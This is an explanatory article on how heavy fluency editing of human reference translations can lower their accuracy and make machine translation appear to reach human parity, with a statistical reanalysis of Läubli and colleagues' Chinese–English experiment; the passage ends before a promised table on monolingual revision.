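# How heavy editing of human reference translations affects measured quality and apparent human–machine parity

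## What is a reference translation, and what does it mean to edit one heavily?

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Researchers usually judge a system's output by comparing it with a person's translation of the same original, or source text. The human translation is called the reference translation, or reference. Evaluators often order references from translation agencies, where an editor may rework the translator's draft before delivery. An editor who attends mainly to how the text reads can lose some of its content. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) reported an experiment in which raters found no significant difference in accuracy between one such heavily edited translation and a machine's, and they advised evaluators not to edit references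 heavily for fluency.

### Yardstick and competitor

A reference can serve as the standard for judging a machine translation. A rater who cannot read the source language compares the machine translation with the reference and judges how much meaning they share. An automatic metric, a program that scores translations, usually makes the same comparison by calculation. In both cases, the reference stands in for the source text and is assumed to be correct.

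That is a strong assumption. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, point out that one sentence can have several quite different correct translations, so a perfect translation loses marks if its structure departs from the reference. A bad reference also produces bad scores. Human raters can show the same bias. In a 2017 evaluation that Hassan and colleagues cite, raters marked more strictly when they worked from a reference than from the source.

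Raters can also judge a reference against the source text alongside machine translations, without knowing who or what produced each one. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did this in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using test sets from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, whose evaluations are the field's main benchmark. Professional translators rated ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. For English to German, three of the ten were human references, and for Chinese to English, two were.

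When researchers compare a machine with a reference translation, they assume the reference shows what a competent human translator can do, even if it contains some errors. If it is worse than that, the comparison favors the machine. Hassan and colleagues found references "of remarkably poor quality" in existing test sets. They had seen crowd workers run the text through an online translation system instead of translating it, and many of these workers seemed to have only a rudimentary grasp of one of the two languages. The team therefore had the source texts translated again before comparing their own system with people.

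### Accuracy and fluency

Accuracy is how fully and correctly a translation keeps the meaning of the source text; many papers call it adequacy. Fluency is how well the translation reads in the target language, and a reader can judge it without seeing the source at all. An invented German news sentence shows how far the two can come apart:

*Weil letzte Woche zwei Mitglieder fehlten, stimmt der Rat am Dienstag erneut über den gekürzten Haushalt ab.*

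One translator writes, "The council will vote on the budget on Tuesday." This is good English, but it omits that the vote is a repeat, that the budget is a reduced one, and that the council has to vote again because two members were absent last week. Someone reading only the English couldn't tell that anything was missing. Another translator renders the same sentence as "Because in the last week two members were absent, votes the council on Tuesday once more about the reduced budget." This version includes all the information, but its English is too unnatural for a newspaper to print.

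Which of these sentences raters prefer depends on their instructions. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed one group of professional translators the source text with two translations and asked which expressed its meaning more adequately. Another group saw only the translations and was asked, "Which text is better English?" The two groups would presumably disagree about the council sentence, because the second group could not penalize the short version for omitting the reason without knowing that the source gave one.

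Freitag and colleagues recount that raters at the first WMT evaluation in 2006 scored accuracy and fluency separately on five-point scales. Later work concluded that the two scores rise and fall together, and from 2017 the official rating concentrated on accuracy. That conclusion is plausible for weak systems, whose bad sentences tend to be bad in every way. It is less safe for an edited human translation, because editing may have improved one quality and worsened the other. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) have returned to separate scores, each from 1 to 100, and argue that any single number gives more weight to some aspects of quality and hides others.

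### From first draft to finished translation

*Translation services* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) known as ISO 17100, is the usual description of professional practice. It sets requirements for agencies and the order of their work. The translator drafts the translation and checks it. A second person then does the revision, which ISO defines as a "bilingual examination of target language content against source language content". A review may follow, a "monolingual examination" of the translation's suitability for its purpose, which ISO says a subject specialist should do. Proofreading comes next, to catch remaining errors before printing, and a project manager makes a final check against the client's specifications.

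Revision is the only compulsory stage in which someone other than the translator reads the text closely. Review and proofreading take place if the client has agreed to them. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017) found that actual workflows are looser. At UN headquarters in New York, a second person revised only the work of junior translators, and project managers ordered proofreading at their discretion, apparently in some cases to make up for the missing revision. Three private agencies with ISO 17100 certificates also answered questions for the study, and the duty to revise every translation came up as one of the most challenging changes. A translation can therefore reach a client after a monolingual edit but without a bilingual one.

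In ISO 17100, the monolingual stages come after the bilingual revision. If a reviewer or proofreader cuts a phrase that carried meaning, the standard provides for no later comparison with the source that would reveal the omission.

Editing terms are used inconsistently, which makes it hard to find out how a given text was edited. ISO (2023), in its current list of terms, defines revision by faithfulness to the source and review by accuracy in the subject matter, so it has no exact name for an edit that aims at style. Läubli and colleagues use "revision" differently when they write that agencies typically revise the first draft for fluency. ISO (2019) conceded that people in the trade use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably for comparing a translation with its source. An evaluator who knows only that an agency "revised" or "proofread" a reference therefore cannot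 tell whether anybody looked at the source text.

### Three jobs under the name of post-editing

The term "post-editing" is also ambiguous. In the ISO standards it means the correction of machine output by a person. ISO (2017) restricts its post-editing standard, ISO 18587, to content from machine translation systems. DIN's *Translation services* (2026) describes a draft of a new version that keeps this restriction with the phrase "non-human translation output". In looser use, the term also covers work on translations that people wrote. That work may be a bilingual revision, in which the editor compares the translation with the source and corrects errors in meaning, or a fluency edit, in which the editor improves the style, often without consulting the source.

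These jobs affect a reference differently. A person who corrects machine output may leave some of the machine's wording in place, so that the reference resembles the output of the systems it is supposed to evaluate. An editor can restore lost content during a bilingual revision, but can do so during a fluency edit only by choosing to open the source. The 2020 warning is about fluency edits of a human first version.

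Balbo, in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, reports a debate among specialists over whether a person who post-edits machine output has revised a translation or only produced a first version that still needs revising. The question now has practical importance for evaluators. WMT (2026) encouraged the people who made its references to start from machine output, and announced that many language pairs would have no human reference. It told developers of automatic metrics that any references would be either post-edited machine output or texts selected by a program.

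How much polishing counts as heavy is a matter of judgement. The ISO definitions set no limit on what an editor may change, and Läubli and colleagues call the editing in their experiment aggressive but don't quantify it. The council sentence can be edited lightly or heavily. A light edit of the clumsy version would yield "Because two members were absent last week, the council will vote again on the reduced budget on Tuesday", which changes the word order but keeps the content. A heavier edit might produce "The council returns to the budget on Tuesday", which is crisper still but omits the absences, the cut and even the vote.

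### How raters score translations

In pairwise ranking, raters see two translations and choose the better one or call a tie. WMT used ranking as its official method from 2008 to 2016, often with more than two translations at once. Raters agree more often when they rank translations than when they score them on a short scale, but a ranking does not show how much better the winner is.

In direct assessment, raters see one translation at a time and score it from 0 to 100. Hassan and colleagues used a version in which bilingual raters saw the source text and moved a slider to show how accurately the translation conveyed its meaning. Some raters are harsher than others, so analysts convert each score into its distance from that rater's average, in standard deviations. If a rater's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, an 85 becomes +1.5.

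In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a passage and record its type and severity. The analyst then adds up the errors' weights, so a higher total means a worse translation. Freitag and colleagues set the weight of a major error at 5 and of most minor errors at 1, with 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. Suppose a rater marks the missing reason in the short council sentence as a major error and the missing "again" and "reduced" as minor ones. The sentence scores 7, all of it for accuracy errors. The clumsy version's points would be for fluency errors. Because MQM records the type of each error, analysts can total accuracy and fluency separately, which a single score from 0 to 100 does not allow.

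WMT has since moved to a cheaper compromise, error span annotation, in which raters mark errors as major or minor without sorting them by type, then give a score from 0 to 100. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested showing raters several translations of a document side by side. Showing three at a time gave the best mix of speed and consistency, and WMT adopted this setup for its 2026 evaluation.

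### The sign test and the meaning of parity

Läubli and colleagues use the two-tailed sign test to decide when a lead in pairwise rankings is more than luck. The test uses only a count of preferences. Suppose raters make twelve comparisons, in which eight favour the human translation, two favour the machine's and two are ties. The analyst drops the ties, which leaves ten comparisons. If raters had no preference, each of the ten would be like the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and 112 of these give a split of 8 to 2 or something more lopsided, in one direction or the other. The test is called two-tailed because it counts both directions. The probability of such a split, known as the p-value, is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. By convention a result is significant when p is at most 0.05, so a split of 9 to 1 would be significant, with p at about 0.02, but 8 to 2 is not.

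Whether a difference is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of ratings. A preference of 7 to 3 gives a p-value of 0.34, which is far from significant, while 70 to 30 gives one below 0.001, although the share is the same. An evaluator who reports "no significant difference" from ten ratings has therefore not shown that the translations are equally good. If raters in general preferred the human translation 70 percent of the time, a test on ten ratings would still fail to detect that preference about 85 percent of the time. Showing that two translations are close to equal requires an equivalence test with enough ratings to make it informative.

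Claims of parity between human and machine translation rest on finding no significant difference, which is weaker than showing equivalence. Hassan and colleagues considered two definitions. The intuitive one is that a machine reaches human parity when a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human one. The statistical one, which they adopted, is that the quality scores of the two show no statistically significant difference over a test set. They had scores rather than preferences, so they used a different test from the sign test, but the logic is the same. Läubli and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the statistical definition does not require. Careless raters and small samples also make parity easier to reach under this definition, because they make a significant difference harder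 to find.

Hassan and colleagues claimed parity only relative to a particular set of human translations, and they did not mean that the machine makes no errors. Their raters judged only meaning. If raters follow their instructions, editing a human translation for fluency can lower its score but not raise it, because they should mark down any content the editor cut and give no credit for smoother English.

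## What did the experiment behind the warning find?

In 2018 Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. For each sentence, nine models proposed eight translations each, and a scoring formula picked one. The team then asked bilingual crowd workers to score the accuracy of the system's translations and of a human translation it had commissioned. The system averaged 69.0 out of 100 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 scores behind each average. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result met the team's definition of parity.

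Two groups separately re-examined the claim within the year. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out that half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. In their ranking experiment, the human translation ranked significantly higher than the machine translation on articles first written in Chinese, but not on those first written in English. They also found mistakes in the human translation. In articles first written in English, one sentence began "Take a look of", and another, about a loft makeover, left out the loft. Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators considered the human translation more accurate than the machine translation when they read whole articles, but not when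 they read single sentences.

In *Evaluating Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Castilho recounts that the two groups met at a conference where both were presenting these results. They decided to write joint recommendations but ran a few more experiments first. In one, published in their 2020 article, they tested how much the verdict on a machine depends on which human translation it is compared with.

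### Three translations of the same articles

For this experiment Läubli and colleagues used only the 123 articles in the test set that were first written in Chinese, which average about eight sentences each. They compared three English versions:

- H_A is the human translation from the Microsoft study. Hassan and colleagues had told the translators to work from scratch, without online translation engines.
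- H_B is a second human translation, which Läubli and colleagues ordered from a different agency. The order included what they call a "post-hoc native English check".
- MT1 is the output of Microsoft's best system, the one that had reached parity with H_A.

The heavy editing in the warning is the English check. In their results, Läubli and colleagues describe H_B as "aggressively edited to ensure target fluency", and they later call the same step proofreading. They don't say whether the editor consulted the Chinese, but their description fits a fluency edit of a human first draft better than a bilingual revision.

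### How the raters worked

The raters were freelance professionals from ProZ, an online marketplace for translators. For each pair of translations, four raters judged accuracy with the Chinese text in front of them, and four judged fluency from the English alone. They ranked the two translations without knowing where either came from. The researchers randomized the order of the items and the side on which each translation appeared.

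Every rater judged 50 whole articles and 104 single sentences. No rater was meant to see the same text in both forms. To catch careless raters, the researchers added a few items in which they had scrambled most of the words of one translation. Anyone who preferred the scrambled version, or called a tie, had probably not read both.

This design yields 200 article ratings and 416 sentence ratings for each question and pair. The comparison of H_A with MT1 reuses the ratings from the 2018 paper but includes only 208 sentence ratings because, contrary to the plan, some raters had judged sentences from articles they had also read in full.

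Even professionals often disagreed. In the 2018 ratings, two raters judging the accuracy of the same article reached the same verdict 49 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent expected by chance. Läubli and colleagues attributed this partly to the high quality of the machine translation and partly to their own instructions, which did not explain how serious different errors were. The raters were not careless, since they missed only one of 40 scrambled articles.

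### What the raters preferred

The table shows the percentage of ratings in which raters preferred each translation. The rest were ties. A dagger marks a difference with p ≤ 0.05 in the sign test.

| Comparison | Accuracy, sentences | Accuracy, articles | Fluency, sentences | Fluency, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H_A to MT1 | 41.4 to 49.5 | 52.0 to 37.0 † | 51.0 to 31.7 † | 49.5 to 22.0 † |
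| H_B to MT1 | 46.6 to 34.6 † | 50.0 to 41.0 | 58.2 to 20.7 † | 61.0 to 18.0 † |
| H_A to H_B | 56.7 to 32.7 † | 64.0 to 27.0 † | 40.4 to 35.6 | 34.0 to 44.0 |

Raters showed no significant preference between the machine translation and H_A only when judging the accuracy of single sentences. They preferred the machine translation 103 times and H_A 86 times, with 19 ties (p = 0.24), which agrees with Microsoft's finding of no significant difference. Over whole articles, they preferred H_A 104 times and the machine translation 74 times, with 22 ties (p ≈ 0.03).

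The machine translated each sentence separately, which caused mistakes that become visible when raters read whole articles. In one report on a Hong Kong event, MT1 translated a festival's name as "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A rater who saw only the second sentence could not have known that the name had changed.

The machine did better on the accuracy of whole articles against H_B than against H_A. H_B won 100 comparisons and lost 82, with 18 ties. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.21), so by the statistical definition the machine has reached parity with H_B. The warning against heavy editing comes from this result, although the counts are not far from those for H_A.

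Läubli and colleagues write that raters found no significant difference in sentence-level accuracy between human and machine translation, citing the comparisons with both H_A and H_B. This is inconsistent with their percentages for H_B, which correspond to 194 wins and 144 losses and give a p-value of about 0.008 on the sign test. Raters who saw one sentence at a time did prefer H_B to MT1 for accuracy, so the apparent parity between the two is confined to whole articles.

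The direct comparison of the two human translations is much less ambiguous. Professional translators who could see the Chinese text judged H_A more accurate in 128 articles and H_B in 54. For single sentences, the counts were 236 and 136 (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). H_B's lower rated accuracy may explain why its lead over the machine had shrunk.

The gain in fluency is less clear. Readers of whole articles favoured H_B, 88 to 68, while readers of single sentences favoured H_A, 168 to 148, and neither difference is significant. The case that H_B reads better therefore depends on how each translation compared with the machine's. In the fluency ratings for whole articles, readers preferred H_B to the machine translation 61.0 percent of the time, and H_A 49.5 percent of the time.

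### What H_B got wrong

To find out why raters found some translations less accurate than others, one author, a native speaker of both Chinese and English, looked for errors in all three translations of the same 150 sentences. The author saw the sentences within their articles, with the translations ordered to hide which was which. The author classified the errors using the categories from Microsoft's own error analysis, which had covered only the machine's output, and a new category for errors that show up only in context.

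The counts below are of sentences with at least one error of the type, so a sentence that lost three phrases counts once.

| Type of error | H_A | H_B | MT1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing words that carry meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| Missing words that grammar requires | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Incorrect words | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Wrong names | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Words that do not go together | 15 | 18 | 27 |
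| Errors visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

H_B omitted meaning-bearing words in 41 percent of the sentences, nearly three times as often as H_A and almost twice as often as the machine. Both differences are significant at the 0.001 level. H_A had fewer omissions than the machine, but not significantly.

The reverse is true of words needed only for grammar, which were missing from seven sentences of H_B, 15 of H_A and 22 of MT1. The difference between H_B and MT1 is significant. An English check would be expected to leave this pattern, since a native reader notices a missing article or preposition at once but has no reason to suspect that a detail was left out.

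On most other types of error, H_B was about as good as H_A and better than the machine translation, MT1. Läubli and colleagues counted the main error types in each sentence. The totals were 129 for H_A, 177 for H_B and 237 for MT1. Without missing words of either sort, they would be 92, 108 and 181. Omissions account for two thirds of the gap between the two human translations, and H_B is clearly better than MT1 on the remaining errors.

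Personal names are an exception. H_B has name errors in ten sentences, as many as the machine translation, while H_A has them in one. That difference is also significant, and polishing the English is not an obvious cause of it.

### The sentences behind the counts

Läubli and colleagues illustrate omission with a news item about Suning, a Chinese retailer. In the Chinese text, insiders say that Suning's top management has recently (近期) met often with Apple to secure a sufficient supply of goods.

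H_B reads, "Suning executives met frequently with Apple in order to prepare enough stock." This is the crispest of the three versions, and nothing in it hints that 近期 ("recently") is missing. Because Chinese verbs have no tense, that was the only word in the original sentence that dated the meetings. Readers of H_B can't tell whether the meetings took place last week or two years ago, which matters in a news report.

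The other two versions keep the date. H_A has the managers meeting "in recent times for the purpose of preparing enough resources", which is stiff, and "resources" is vaguer than H_B's "stock". MT1 has "recently, Suning executives have been meeting with Apple frequently" and mentions "an adequate supply". A rater comparing H_A with H_B for accuracy has to weigh H_B's missing date against H_A's vague noun. Comparing H_B with MT1 is easier, because MT1's sentence is complete and reads well enough.

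H_B changed the meaning of a sentence on the history of the sweet potato. According to the Chinese source, the now more or less mainstream view is that the plant was introduced by three main routes. H_B translates this as "There are currently three theories in regards to how the sweet potato was introduced." This turns three routes within one view into three competing theories, so readers will think that historians disagree. H_B also omits the word "mainstream", which could have corrected that impression.

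H_A stays closer, with "mainstream perspectives" that "point to three channels". MT1 keeps the single point of view but says that the introduction "has three main lines", a poor word for routes. Läubli and colleagues print the example to illustrate that mistake and do not comment on H_B. For a reader who cares about the facts, H_B's "theories" is probably worse than "lines", because an English reader may stumble over "lines" and guess what it means but has no reason to suspect "theories".

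A third example concerns a company in Qingdao. Its plant in the old town stopped all production at the end of last year, and the company moved to a new site. In H_B the company "had a plant in Qingdao's old town but was shut down last year", which leaves out that this happened at the end of the year and makes it sound as if the company itself had closed. MT1 keeps "at the end of last year" but misplaces it in a barely grammatical sentence. The move is missing from all three versions as printed.

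MT1 translates one sentence at a time, which leads to mistakes that H_B avoids. In a passage about the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin, a woman, H_B refers to "her family" and "her hardship" throughout. MT1 has "his family" and then calls the hard work "their", as if it were her parents'. Such mistakes help to explain why raters found H_B far more fluent than MT1 even though H_B had lost more of the content.

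### What the authors recommended

Läubli and colleagues interpret the missing words as a sign that proofreading "resulted in drops of content in favour of fluency". In their account, the editing made H_B more fluent but enough less accurate that raters could no longer distinguish its accuracy from that of the machine translation. They therefore advise evaluators not to edit reference translations heavily for fluency. This advice does not rule out lighter editing or a revision that compares the translation with the source.

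When Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2019) released their data, they summarized this part of the work as showing that the machine made significantly more errors than the human translation in Microsoft's dataset (H_A). The summary does not mention H_B or its editing, which were not the main point of the experiment at first.

Their other four recommendations are to choose professional translators as raters, evaluate whole documents instead of sentences, assess fluency as well as accuracy, and use source texts that are not themselves translations.

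The advice on raters and source texts comes from an earlier ranking experiment by Toral and colleagues. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked H_A, MT1 and Google Translate. The professionals ranked H_A significantly ahead of MT1. The researchers also ranked H_A first, but by a smaller, non-significant margin. On articles first written in English, MT1 ranked slightly ahead of H_A, again not significantly. An evaluation with inexpert raters and translated source texts can therefore produce parity even when the human translation has not been badly edited.

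Läubli and colleagues note that WMT had already adopted two of their recommendations in 2019, when it switched to original source texts and let raters see the surrounding document. Under the new rules, human translation from English into Czech was rated significantly better than a machine system that had beaten it the year before. They do not list their recommendation on editing references among the changes. They also acknowledge that their results come from a small number of raters, one language direction and one kind of text, and that a single person did the error analysis.

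## How strongly does that experiment support its conclusion?

The warning against heavy editing combines four claims: H_B is less accurate than H_A, it is also more fluent, the English check caused both differences, and the loss of accuracy makes a machine translation look as good as a human one. The evidence for them is uneven. Most of the tests below are new calculations from the percentages that Läubli and colleagues published.

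### Is H_B less accurate?

The finding that H_B is less accurate than H_A has the strongest support. When ties are excluded, professional translators preferred H_A in 70 percent of whole-article comparisons and 63 percent of single-sentence comparisons. The error analysis, which used a different method and a different reader, also favours H_A.

One weakness is that the ratings are not independent. Two raters judged each sentence, so the 416 ratings cover only 208 sentences. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, Haddow and Koehn, 2019) argues that the sample size should be the number of distinct texts. It found that Microsoft's evaluation covered only 181 distinct sentences, despite its many scores.

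Halving the counts is the harshest correction for this, because it treats every second rating as adding nothing. H_A's lead over H_B on sentences then shrinks from 236–136 to 118–68, and p is still below 0.001. Halving would be right only if two raters of the same sentence always agreed. Läubli and colleagues measured agreement in the 2018 ratings of H_A and MT1 with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For accuracy, kappa was only 0.13 to 0.14. A milder correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per text and ρ is the correlation between them. With two ratings per sentence and kappa as an estimate of ρ, the variance grows by about 14 percent instead of doubling.

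The count of omissions depends on one co-author's judgement of which missing words carried meaning, and no one else checked it. But the difference is large enough that about 26 of the 62 omissions in H_B would have to be wrongly counted, with none of H_A's 22 wrong, before it stopped being statistically significant.

H_A was not an especially high standard for comparison. The same co-author found errors in more than half of its sentences. Toral and colleagues suspected that it was the work of inexperienced translators or badly post-edited machine output, but their examples come from articles originally written in English, which the H_B experiment did not include.

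### Is H_B more fluent?

The direct comparison of the two human translations was inconclusive. Readers slightly preferred H_B for whole articles and H_A for single sentences, but neither preference was statistically significant.

The indirect evidence comes from comparisons with MT1. On whole articles, readers preferred H_B to MT1 in 77 percent of untied fluency ratings and preferred H_A to MT1 in 69 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce (p about 0.12). On single sentences, the shares were 74 and 62 percent, and the gap was significant (p about 0.005). But H_A came out slightly ahead of H_B when readers compared the two directly on single sentences. The direct comparison deserves more weight because the same readers saw both human translations side by side.

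The error analysis adds a little support. H_B had fewer missing grammatical words than H_A and about as many sentences with ungrammatical word choices (16 against 18), but neither difference is significant. H_B may well read somewhat better, but the experiment's evidence for that is much weaker than its evidence for what H_B lost.

### Did the editing cause the difference?

H_A and H_B came from different agencies. Different people translated the articles, and they may have had different instructions, deadlines and rates of pay. Any of these differences could have made H_B less accurate. The researchers report no ratings of H_B's first draft, from before the English check, which they would have needed to isolate the effect of the editing.

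H_A may have been edited too. Hassan and colleagues mention no revision, but agencies often revise translations before delivery, so the experiment may compare a lightly edited text with a heavily edited one.

Läubli and colleagues list several other reasons a human translation may be poor. The translator may misunderstand the source, write in a second language, lack time or motivation, or start from machine output. A hurried translator could have dropped "recently" from the Suning sentence before any editor saw it.

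The pattern of errors is the best evidence that editing caused the problem. General carelessness should produce more mistakes of most kinds, but H_B has far more omissions than H_A and almost the same number of sentences with wrong words that change the meaning (36 against 33). An editor who trimmed a competent draft without checking it against the Chinese source would leave this pattern, but so would a translator with a free, concise style. H_B also has more errors in personal names, which suggests that editing was not the only cause and that the agencies also differed in care.

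The evidence justifies the cautious wording in the authors' error analysis but not the stronger wording in their conclusion. In the error analysis, they call the omissions "an indication" that proofreading removed content. In the conclusion, they say they "showed" that aggressive editing can reduce accuracy until people cannot tell the result from machine translation.

### Did H_B make the machine look equal?

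The case for apparent parity rests on two results for whole articles. Raters significantly preferred H_A to the machine translation for accuracy (104 to 74), but their preference for H_B was not significant (100 to 82). Showing that the machine did better against H_B requires testing the difference between these two results, because one p-value below 0.05 and another above it are not enough to show that they differ.

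Excluding ties, H_A won 58.4 percent of its comparisons with MT1 and H_B won 54.9 percent. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.2 points (p ≈ 0.5) and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −7 to +14 points. H_B may therefore have done much worse against MT1 than H_A did, equally well, or somewhat better.

A few different verdicts would have changed whether each result was significant. H_A's lead would not have been significant if two of H_A's 104 wins had gone to the machine. H_B's lead would have been significant if five of the machine's 82 wins had gone to H_B.

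The test was also too weak for its failure to detect a difference to mean much. Graham and colleagues calculated that if raters in general preferred one translation by 55 to 45, which is about H_B's lead, a test on 55 texts would detect the preference 14 percent of the time and a test on 110 texts 25 percent. Reaching 80 percent would take about 550 texts. Their figures are for a different test, but they note that the sign test has similar power for small differences.

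These figures matter because the ratings covered few articles. The 2020 article describes two separate sets of documents. But in *Has Neural Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, the notes to their published data, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) say that both sets in the H_A comparison contained the same 55 articles and differed only in the five they scrambled to check the raters. The 200 ratings therefore include up to four of each article. The milder correction for repeated ratings raises the p-value for H_A's lead from 0.03 to about 0.06, and halving the counts raises it to about 0.14. With either adjustment, the machine reaches statistical parity with H_A too.

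Graham and colleagues evaluated H_A and MT1 again. Crowd workers rated roughly 900 sentences of each, in their original order within the articles, and H_A scored significantly higher, at 80.3 to 76.5. When the workers rated whole articles, a little over 100 for each translation, H_A led by 78.9 to 76.0, but the difference was not significant. Graham and colleagues declined to call this parity because the test was too weak to detect the difference. The human translation was the same in both cases, so editing cannot explain why the lead was significant only when workers rated sentences.

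Weak tests are common in machine translation. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons between systems at Microsoft, with about 600 scores per system in each. For Chinese to English, these evaluations could reliably detect differences above 2.6 points on the 100-point scale, but the median difference between systems was 1.5. They conclude that when the p-value is high, such an experiment is not much better than a coin toss at identifying the better system.

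### Preferences that form a circle

For single sentences, the accuracy ratings contradict the warning. Läubli and colleagues write that H_B "does worse than the other two translations" for accuracy, but in their table H_B is ahead of MT1 on both sentences and articles. The p-value for H_B's lead on sentences rises from 0.008 to about 0.01 with the milder correction for repeated ratings, and to about 0.06 when the counts are halved. They reported no significant difference and may have counted sentences instead of ratings, but they counted every rating when they tested H_A against MT1.

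The three comparisons of single sentences for accuracy cannot all fit one ranking:

| Preferred translation | Other translation | Ratings | Share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | H_A | 103 to 86 | 54% |
| H_A | H_B | 236 to 136 | 63% |
| H_B | MT1 | 194 to 144 | 57% |

H_B, the version that editing had supposedly weakened, did better against the machine than H_A, with a share of 57 percent compared with 46 percent. The difference is significant (p about 0.008).

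MT1's lead over H_A is the weakest part of the circle. It isn't significant, and it comes from only two raters. One preferred the machine 59 to 42, and the other split evenly, 44 to 44. Adding the two raters whom Läubli and colleagues excluded puts H_A ahead, 184 to 179, and the circle disappears. But those two had read some of the articles in full, which may have changed how they judged the sentences, so it would be wrong simply to add them back.

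Even then, the sizes of the leads are inconsistent. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each translation a single strength, so H_A's odds of beating MT1 should equal its odds of beating H_B times H_B's odds of beating MT1. H_A beat H_B at odds of 236/136, or 1.74, and H_B beat MT1 at odds of 194/144, or 1.35. H_A should therefore beat MT1 at odds of about 2.34, or in 70 percent of untied comparisons. It won 46 percent, or 51 percent when the excluded raters are included. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a discrepancy, even if the counts are halved.

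Raters may have applied different standards in the different comparisons. Most of the 2018 accuracy raters were native speakers of Chinese, and Läubli and colleagues suggested that such raters might favour the machine translation because it follows the Chinese more literally. If the later group had a different mix of native languages, it may have judged H_B differently. Raters may also judge an omission more harshly when the other translation is good. H_B's missing phrases are conspicuous next to H_A but may seem minor next to a clumsy machine sentence.

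Scores can shift even when the texts and raters hardly change. Hassan and colleagues ran the same evaluation three times on the same sentences, with almost the same crowd workers. MT1's average score was 1.3 points higher than H_A's in the first round, but the two averages were within 0.1 point of each other in the second and third.

### What supports the study

The error analysis supports apparent parity better than the rankings do, because one person judged all three translations of the same 150 sentences. MT1 and H_B both had errors in significantly more sentences than H_A, and did not differ significantly from each other. By contrast, the rankings of whole articles against the machine do not establish a significant difference between the two human translations. But if a sentence with two types of error counts twice, H_B has significantly fewer errors than MT1, so the result depends on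 how errors are counted. Both counts also include grammatical errors, so they do not measure accuracy alone.

The finding on accuracy is more credible because the raters were professionals working blind, and because the direct comparison of H_A and H_B gave the same result for sentences and for articles. Läubli and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and narrow in scope, and call for experiments with more raters, languages and kinds of text.

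Their practical concern does not depend entirely on who removed the content. A professional agency delivered a translation with many omissions, and an evaluator who read only the English could easily have accepted it. It is unclear how many of the omissions the English check caused and how much the omissions helped the machine. Läubli and colleagues have published their experimental data, so a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between texts could estimate the machine's standing better than rough corrections to the printed percentages. Establishing what caused the omissions would require comparing the same translation before and after editing.

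## Why can polishing a translation for fluency make it less accurate?

Editing a translation for fluency can easily remove phrases, though it may not be what removed the ones missing from H_B. Several researchers have counted the errors that editors overlook or introduce.

### What an editor cannot see without the source

Suppose a translator delivers this draft of a local news item, invented here for illustration:

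*The ministry has for the time being closed the bridge to vehicles of more than 3.5 tonnes, after at an inspection cracks in two of the supports came to light.*

Every detail comes from the source text, which the editor does not open. The editor cuts "for the time being" because it holds up the sentence. "Vehicles of more than 3.5 tonnes" sounds like a regulation, so the editor writes "lorries", the more usual word. The last clause is awkward, and the editor folds it into the rest:

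*The ministry has closed the bridge to lorries after inspectors found cracks in its supports.*

The edited version is half as long and in much better English, but the closure no longer sounds temporary, heavy coaches can apparently still cross, and the damage may affect every support. The editor saw each change only as an improvement. Translators do pad their sentences, and cutting the padding helps the reader, but a phrase may also be clumsy because the translator was trying to keep a detail that the target language can't express neatly. An editor who reads only the translation can't tell which is the case.

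Careful editors check the source when a passage looks suspicious, but they won't check it for the shortened sentence because nothing there looks wrong. A proofreader who later reads only the English will approve the sentence for the same reason.

Polishing can also hide a translator's mistakes. A mistranslated sentence often reads oddly, and that oddness is the only warning a reader gets. If the editor guesses at the meaning and smooths the sentence out, the mistake may remain with nothing to alert the reader to it.

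### Revising with and without the source

In an early experiment by Brunette, Gagnon and Hine (2005), described in Mossop's *Empirical studies of revision* (2007), 14 professional translators revised 23 translations against the source and then, a few days later, revised the same translations without it. A panel of university instructors and professional revisers judged the changes. In the texts translated into French, the revisers left 727 errors uncorrected with the source and 890 without it. Without the source, they corrected only 81 errors and introduced 89 new ones.

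With the source, the revisers introduced more errors (113) but also corrected far more. Assuming the drafts contained the same 971 errors on both occasions, they corrected 244 with the source and introduced about five errors for every ten they corrected, compared with eleven for every ten without it. Brunette and colleagues called monolingual revision "even less helpful than no revision". Their revisers were not used to working without the source, which may have made the results worse, but they had seen the source texts only days before, which should have helped. The counts also mix errors of meaning with errors of language.

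Robert (2014), in *La relecture unilingue*, treated fluency and accuracy separately. Sixteen professional revisers each worked on four press releases that students had translated from Dutch into French. They used a different procedure for each text. In the monolingual procedure, they read the translation and consulted the source only when in doubt. A panel had agreed beforehand on the errors in the drafts, and the table shows the average share that the revisers corrected.

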